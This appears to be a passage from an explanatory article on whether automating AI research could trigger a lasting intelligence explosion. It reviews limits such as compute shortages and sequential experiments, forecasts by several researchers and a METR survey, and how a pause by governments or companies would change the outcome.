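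### Would an acceleration last?

Twenty-two researchers think the assisted stage could become a self-sustaining takeoff, including neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years and that a software-driven intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence so far. They expect newer systems to be close to the strength needed for one.

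Agreement among people from rival companies and universities is notable, but it isn't the same as 22 separate estimates. The group cites Cunningham and colleagues for the claim that the threshold is near, and two of its members, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, wrote some of the main studies of how an explosion might happen. The group acknowledges that the evidence on experiment compute is mixed, that the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is indirect, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

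The feedback could also pass the threshold and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think AI is likely to cause some growth spurts because it will improve certain parts of training more than others. If half the cost of training comes from steps that AI can improve, making those steps ten times cheaper raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Making them another ten times cheaper adds only 9%. Some improvements are also limited because little inefficiency remains. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

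A shortage of training compute could also end a spurt, because some methods help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In their most extreme example, ability equals compute multiplied by the lower of compute and algorithm quality. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more until the company gets more compute.

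Some research steps may also have to happen in order. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million extra researchers can't run them all at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could delay an explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have mostly tested the equations behind estimates of r against growth of a few per cent a year. We can't tell from those data what happens when the research workforce grows a hundredfold within months.

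An acceleration might last but affect only abilities whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while AI improves more slowly at judgement or at learning unfamiliar jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread if, for example, an agent trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

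Politics and a lack of money could also hold back a takeoff. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI research.

Even so, two of the economists wrote in their research note for METR that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. (The note gives their view, not METR's.) They considered possible shortages of data, compute and experiments, and the chance that AI's gains would be too specialised, but didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits. The lack of a proven obstacle is a reason to take a long acceleration seriously, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

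### What forecasters expect

Todd extrapolates a trend to forecast near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2027. Similarly, the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic would reach 90% in December 2027 if it kept rising by about four points a month.

Chan and colleagues instead extrapolate from the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It has recently doubled about every three months, and on that trend AI could do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They call this tentative, and a company might not want to give AI a months-long project with only a 50% chance of success.

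These trends show how much research AI can do, but not how much faster the models would then improve. Clark's forecast, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, has the same limit. In May 2026, he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic has described a less complete change, in which people only set the direction. That would still be researcher-assisted iteration, but people's share of the work might be small enough for the loop to sustain itself.

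Other forecasts model the mechanism. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in one year. The AI Futures Project's model starts earlier, with AI that speeds up coding, and includes the possibility that AI becomes better than people at choosing research directions. Tadepalli's model leaves out that possibility, so the two models could disagree even with the same efficiency data.

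A forecast of takeoff needs both the date of automation and its effect. If Clark's 60% and Davidson and Houlden's 60% are treated as successive steps, there would be a 36% chance that an automated researcher is built by the end of 2028 and a threefold acceleration follows. This is only a rough guide because the two forecasts define automation differently, but it is well above forecasts from a year or so earlier.

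METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey published in August 2025, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. Two years of progress had to match the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, measured in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

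METR also asked what would change their minds. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. Supposing that AI beat people on day-long tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

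The survey had 18 participants, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. It also came before most of the evidence from Anthropic. A doubling on well-specified tasks at one company falls short of the survey's threshold. Two qualifying years would have to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029.

### What a pause would change

All of these curves assume that companies keep going as fast as they can. Governments or companies could decide to slow down or pause, and the effect of a pause depends on whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

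If a company's research effort doubles every year, r is 1, and no work is duplicated, its algorithms also become twice as efficient every year. Suppose the company stops all research for six months but keeps hiring and buying chips. It ends the pause six months behind schedule. Six months later it is four months behind, and two years after that it is about one month behind. The delay shrinks because the missed work is a shrinking share of all the research the company has done.

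In a closed loop with a fixed stock of chips, the company would never catch up, and every later milestone would arrive exactly six months late. If progress was accelerating, the company would also fall further and further behind where it would have been without the pause. So the same pause causes a more lasting delay after a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, although it may be harder to arrange by then. Chan and colleagues warn that progress would outpace normal policymaking, and want governments to prepare their options in advance.

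The effect of a pause also depends on what the company stops. If it delays a public release but keeps using the new model for research internally, the feedback loop continues. If it takes AI agents away from researchers, better models no longer speed up research, though people can carry on without them. If agents had doubled the company's pace, six months without them would delay progress by about three months. Halting large training runs has a less predictable effect, because researchers can keep collecting ideas for the next run. The next model may then be an unusually large improvement, which could look like a sudden acceleration to someone who didn't know about the pause.

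A pause at one company may barely slow the field if its competitors continue. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest developing ways to check that everyone keeps to an agreement. They also propose possible limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, but caution that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

Tadepalli would aim such limits at efficiency. In that model, an explosion is impossible if each doubling of research effort brings no more than one doubling of efficiency, however many tasks AI can do. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings, so a cap would have to lower the returns by only about 6%. At the top of the 95% interval, 2.52, it would have to lower them by 60%. A regulator would need much better data from the companies to know how large a reduction was needed.
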